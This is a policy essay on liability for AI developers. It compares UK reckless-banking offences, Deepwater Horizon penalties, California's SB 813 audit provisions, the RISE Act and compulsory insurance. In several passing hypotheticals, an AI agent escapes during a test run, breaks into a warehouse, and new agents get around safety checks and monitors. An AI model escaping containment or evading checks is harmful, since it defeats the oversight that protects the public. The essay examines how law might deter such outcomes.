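After the financial crisis of 2008, British taxpayers rescued several banks, but regulators punished hardly any of the people who had run them. A parliamentary commission recommended a new crime of reckless misconduct in managing a bank, and Parliament created one in 2013. Since March 2016, a senior manager has faced up to seven years in prison if:

- she took or agreed to a decision about how the bank did business, or failed to take steps to prevent it;
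- she knew at the time that it might cause the bank to fail;
- her conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in her position;
- the decision did cause the bank to fail.

An equivalent crime for AI disasters could cover a head of testing who read a warning that the agent might escape and started the run anyway, but not the engineer who left a server off a list, because he didn't know of the danger.

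The crime accompanies the Senior Managers Regime, under which regulators approve each senior manager and the bank records what she is responsible for. Similar records would also help at an AI lab where three people each know part of a danger, because they would show which manager should have put the parts together.

The regime still lets regulators fine or ban managers for carelessness if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, which failed and locked many people out. The bank paid customers £32.7 million in redress, and regulators fined it £48.65 million. In 2023 a regulator also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to ensure the bank properly supervised its main supplier.

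The bank compensated the customers, so they did not need to prove what Abarca knew. It also had to pay for ordinary failures, which gave it a reason to prevent them. The crime gives managers another reason not to gamble with the bank, but there are no known prosecutions for it, and few British banks have failed since 2016. An AI crime that applied only after a catastrophe would probably be used as rarely. It would also give executives a reason not to ask about dangers. Regulators' power to act against careless managers reduces that problem, because a manager who never asks has not taken reasonable steps.

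There is some evidence that the rules frightened people. In October 2014, British newspapers reported that two HSBC directors intended to leave because of them, though two directors are too few to show an effect on recruitment. At that time, managers would have had to prove that they had taken reasonable steps. Parliament dropped this requirement in 2016, and the regulator now has to prove that they did not. In a 2020 evaluation by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour, though they were answering their own regulator.

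In the United States, the Sanders–Casar bill similarly reserves prison for decision-makers who break its ban recklessly. The strongest objection to punishing managers only for recklessness is that shareholders pay for an executive's carelessness while she keeps her bonus. British rules partly address this by requiring large banks to be able to reclaim bonuses years after paying them. An AI company could also make bonuses reclaimable without exposing its engineers to prosecution.

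### Deepwater Horizon and the price of gross negligence

American law on oil spills varies the sanction with the company's fault. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the company responsible for an offshore well must pay for the clean-up and for other people's losses even if it was careful. The Clean Water Act adds a civil penalty for each barrel spilled, which goes to the government. In 2010 the limits were as follows:

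| Cause of the spill | Limit on damages, besides clean-up costs | Maximum civil penalty per barrel |
|---|---|---|
| No fault, or ordinary negligence | $75 million | $1,100 |
| Breach of a federal safety rule by the company | None | $1,100 |
| Gross negligence or wilful misconduct | None | $4,300 |

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, and oil flowed from BP's well for 87 days. In September 2014, federal judge Carl Barbier found that BP had been grossly negligent, partly because its staff had misread a pressure test that should have warned them the well was not sealed. He found the rig's owner, Transocean, and the cement contractor, Halliburton, merely negligent.

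Barbier later ruled that 3.19 million barrels had entered the sea. BP's maximum civil penalty was therefore $13.7 billion, compared with $3.5 billion for ordinary negligence. BP settled that part of the case for $5.5 billion, or about $1,700 a barrel, which is more than the law allowed without gross negligence. The finding of gross negligence would also have removed the $75 million limit on damages, but BP had waived that limit in 2010 while denying gross negligence.

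Anadarko owned a quarter of the well but had no part in running it. Barbier did not blame the company for the spill, but still ordered it to pay a penalty of $159.5 million, or $50 a barrel.

Under the Oil Pollution Act, fishermen and hotels could claim lost profits even though the oil had damaged none of their property. A similar law for AI would help the shops that lost sales when the warehouse's food spoiled. Within two months of the spill, BP agreed to put $20 billion into a trust for claims, and its first claims programme paid about $6 billion to more than 220,000 people and businesses. But if a smaller company had caused the spill and kept the $75 million limit on its liability, victims would have depended on a government fund, financed by a tax on oil, that could pay up to $1 billion per spill at the time.

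A limit on damages can also make companies less careful. If the law limited damages for ordinary carelessness to $1 billion, even a rich developer would have as little reason to pay for precautions as one with only $1 billion in assets. The oil law reduces this danger by removing the limit when a company breaks a federal safety rule. That works only if regulators have written good rules, and there are few detailed rules for containing AI agents. A national commission on the spill recommended raising the oil law's limit substantially, but Congress did not, and regulators have adjusted it only for inflation.

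Ramakrishnan has suggested caps on damages as one way to keep liability from discouraging useful AI. Legislators who want to adapt the oil law for AI should copy the way its penalties rise with fault before they copy its cap. But $10.2 billion of BP's possible penalty depended on whether its negligence was "gross", a word courts define in different ways. The strongest objection to large jumps in penalties between levels of fault is that companies will spend years arguing about the label. Judges can reduce the jump by setting penalties below the maximum, as Barbier did for Anadarko.

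The spill also shows how such laws can reach honest employees. The Clean Water Act makes ordinary negligence a crime as well as a ground for a civil penalty. Prosecutors charged BP's two supervisors on the rig, Donald Vidrine and Robert Kaluza, with manslaughter in 2012 but later dropped those charges. Vidrine pleaded guilty to a minor offence under the Clean Water Act and received ten months' probation. A jury acquitted Kaluza in 2016, more than three years after his indictment. A law could raise an AI company's penalties for gross negligence without making its employees' mistakes a crime.

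### What SB 813 gives developers who pass an audit

A safe harbour protects a company from some liability if it meets stated conditions. Illinois's SB 3444 would offer this protection to companies that publish safety documents, while California's SB 813 originally offered it to companies that obtained a certificate. The version of SB 813 that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 kept almost none of that protection.

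| Text | What the developer must do | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | Have its AI system certified by a private body | A defence against everything but claims of intentional misconduct |
| SB 813, amendments agreed in April 2025 | The same | A presumption that it took due care, which contrary evidence can overcome |
| SB 813, as signed | Have an audit under a standard identified by the state | A court can consider the audit |
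| RISE Act, 2025 | Publish technical documents and keep them current | Immunity for some errors, unless it was reckless or worse |

The first version of SB 813 would have protected even reckless developers, as well as anyone who used a certified system. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified driving software but still puts the cars on the road, where one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer. The committee also warned that businesses would have a reason not to examine a certified system, because ignorance would help them show that they had not intended harm.

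The amended version would have helped developers much less. A claimant already has to produce evidence that the developer was careless, and under the amendment that evidence could have been enough to overcome the presumption.

The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to have an audit. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says the exact meaning is unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. Courts could probably have done so anyway, since they already consider whether a defendant followed industry standards. An audit could also hurt the developer. If the auditors had told the lab that nobody was checking its list of servers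 and the lab did nothing, the warehouse company would want to show the jury their report.

It is also unclear which audits will count. The clause covers those that follow a standard "identified under this chapter". An earlier version, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), would have created a commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards for AI systems and review them every year. The final law has no such commission and mainly requires a state agency to set criteria for the auditors and revise them "as appropriate". An executive order requires the agency to publish these criteria by May 2027.

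SB 813 therefore leaves the negligence rule in place. Victims can still recover damages from careless developers, and employees gain no new protection. The bill might make developers somewhat more careful if auditors find problems that the labs missed, but the labs that most need an audit can refuse one.

Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of the certifiers. It supported both the original immunity and the version with state standards. A group of academics and civil society experts also supported the original immunity, arguing that independent experts could update safety standards faster than a government agency. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the final law. Also according to the report, the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed it because a separate Californian system could add to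 conflicting rules.

#### Immunity for professional tools

The RISE Act would give developers more protection than SB 813 but in fewer situations. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) would make a developer immune when its product made an error while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, was using it to serve a client. The developer would have to publish the instructions that shape the product's behaviour and a description of its testing and limitations. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. It would not apply to the warehouse break-in, because no professional was using the agent to serve a client.

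Suppose a developer carelessly tests a medical model, which then recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug. A doctor follows the recommendation and the patient is injured. The patient can sue the doctor, who probably has insurance. But if the doctor had good reason to trust the model, she was not negligent, and the patient cannot recover damages from her or the developer. The bill's definition of an error even includes false outputs whose harm a reasonable developer could have foreseen, and negligence law would normally make the developer pay for these errors.

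In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the bill's sponsor, Senator Cynthia Lummis, denies that the bill creates blanket immunity and says professionals must still verify what the AI tells them. That duty is a good reason to hold a doctor responsible for skipping an obvious check, but it doesn't explain why the developer should be excused when no reasonable check would have caught the error. The bill could also discourage doctors from using AI, since they would be the only people left to sue. AI Now Institute's *Reject Federal Sandbox and Civil Immunity Bills* objects that such immunity would stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no cosponsors and no action after the bill's introduction in June 2025.

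Dean Ball's draft federal law, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), would instead follow California's SB 53 and require the biggest AI developers to publish safety frameworks. Ball doubts that liability makes companies careful, but his draft still describes tort law's duty of reasonable care as better suited to AI than fixed regulations are.

#### When the standard is weak or out of date

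A safe harbour works only as well as the certifier's standard. Suppose California had passed the original SB 813, and a certifier required the $40 million of checks in the warehouse example, leaving $50 million a year in expected harm. New agents then find ways around the checks, raising expected harm to $150 million. For another $15 million, the developer could install a monitor that brings the harm back to $50 million. A certified developer would have no financial reason to do so, because it would owe nothing either way. Society would lose $85 million a year until the certifier changed its standard. Under ordinary negligence law, the developer would install the monitor at once to avoid up to $150 million a year in expected damages.

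The original bill let the attorney general remove a certifier whose methods had become obsolete, but a developer would have kept its defence as long as its system was certified when the injury happened. The RISE Act would require developers to update their documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new, material way the product fails. A developer that never looked for such failures would not trigger the second deadline. The documents would also have to be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers", which is easy to meet if the whole industry does poor work. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, by contrast, a court can find the whole industry careless.

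Competition among certifiers could weaken standards further. The Senate committee feared that they would attract business by asking less of developers. SB 813 now bars designated auditors from charging fees that depend on the result, but a developer still chooses and pays its auditor. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs.

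An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a way to reduce false reporting by auditors. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues arranged for some factories to have randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and whose readings other inspectors sometimes checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limits, and the factories polluted less. The researchers tested several changes together, so random assignment alone may not explain the result.

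In November 2026, Newsom's expert panel recommended that California consider assigning auditors to AI companies. It also wanted the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These changes would make an audit better evidence of care. But a presumption that victims can overcome is still safer than immunity, because it lets a jury consider dangers that emerged after the state wrote its standard.

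### Making developers buy insurance

Compulsory insurance could pay victims when a developer can't afford the damages it owes. It could also make developers safer if insurers inspected them and charged careless companies more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when this safety benefit outweighs moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care because somebody else will pay. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

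The developer in the earlier example has only $1 billion in assets, skips $40 million of precautions and so runs a 2% risk of disaster each year. Suppose the law requires it to buy $2 billion of insurance. If the insurer can see how careful the developer is, and we ignore the insurer's own costs, a careless developer pays a premium of $40 million a year and loses an average of another $20 million a year of its own money. A careful developer pays almost no premium, because under a negligence rule it would owe victims nothing. Spending $40 million on precautions therefore saves the developer $20 million a year overall.

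If the insurer cannot tell whether the developer takes precautions, it charges the same premium either way. Carelessness then costs the developer only the $20 million risk to its own assets, so it still skips the precautions. Insurance could even make a richer developer less careful. A company with $3 billion of its own would normally take the precautions, but not if a policy with a fixed premium covered the whole loss.

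#### Which insurance to require

Trout expects little benefit from a law that makes many AI businesses buy about $100 million of cover and lets insurers exclude catastrophes. Insurers would compete on price and wait to see what went wrong. The largest companies would use captives, which are insurers they own, and these would have little reason to challenge their parent companies' decisions.

Trout prefers to require only the few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, such as attacks on critical infrastructure. Captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure, would not qualify. Existing policies almost always exclude some of these risks. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for a premium of 6% to 10% of the insured amount, but they would probably not offer much more than $500 million.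 Trout therefore wants the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the government could force insurance companies to provide the cover jointly.

A mutual could borrow engineers from its members and fund safety research that benefits them all. Trout cites studies in which insurers with a monopoly invested more in preventing losses because no rival could take the customers they had made safer. But a mutual also lets competitors control the insurer that inspects them, and they might all prefer lenient inspections.

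Under a negligence rule, a single insurer for the whole industry could save money by keeping the accepted level of care low, because developers that met it would owe nothing. Trout expects such an insurer to bring the worst companies up to the industry standard but not necessarily to raise the standard, and so prefers strict liability. Courts would reduce this problem if they followed *The T.J. Hooper*, which held that a company can be negligent even when it follows industry custom.

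If AI developers were liable only for deliberate misconduct, compulsory insurance would cover few losses. Victims of ordinary carelessness would have no claim for the insurer to pay. California also forbids insurers to cover losses that a policyholder caused wilfully, although they can cover negligence.

#### What victims and employees would get

A $2 billion policy would cover only a fifth of the $10 billion of spoiled food. The American nuclear industry supplements insurance with a shared fund. Operators carry $500 million of insurance for each site, and if an accident causes more damage than that, every operator must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which makes about $16 billion available in total. Each operator therefore has a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. There are far fewer frontier developers than reactors, so five of them would have to contribute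 $1.6 billion each to cover the remaining $8 billion. Careful developers would resent paying for a rival's mistake, and a small developer might be unable to pay its share.

Insurance doesn't deter honest employees from serving, since the company buys the policy and the insurer mainly wants to prevent the next claim. But it may not encourage them to be candid. Trout acknowledges cases in which insurers encouraged policyholders to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. An insurance requirement would work better if developers also had to keep safety records and report incidents, and if the reports had some protection.

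Weil also favours compulsory insurance. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff raise the strongest objection, arguing from the history of cyber insurance that insurers will struggle to judge how dangerous a particular AI company is. Trout replies that a government agency would struggle too, because most of the experts work for the developers. That is true, but a regulator can order a test to stop even when it cannot measure the risk, while an insurer in the same position may charge a careful lab and a careless one the same price.
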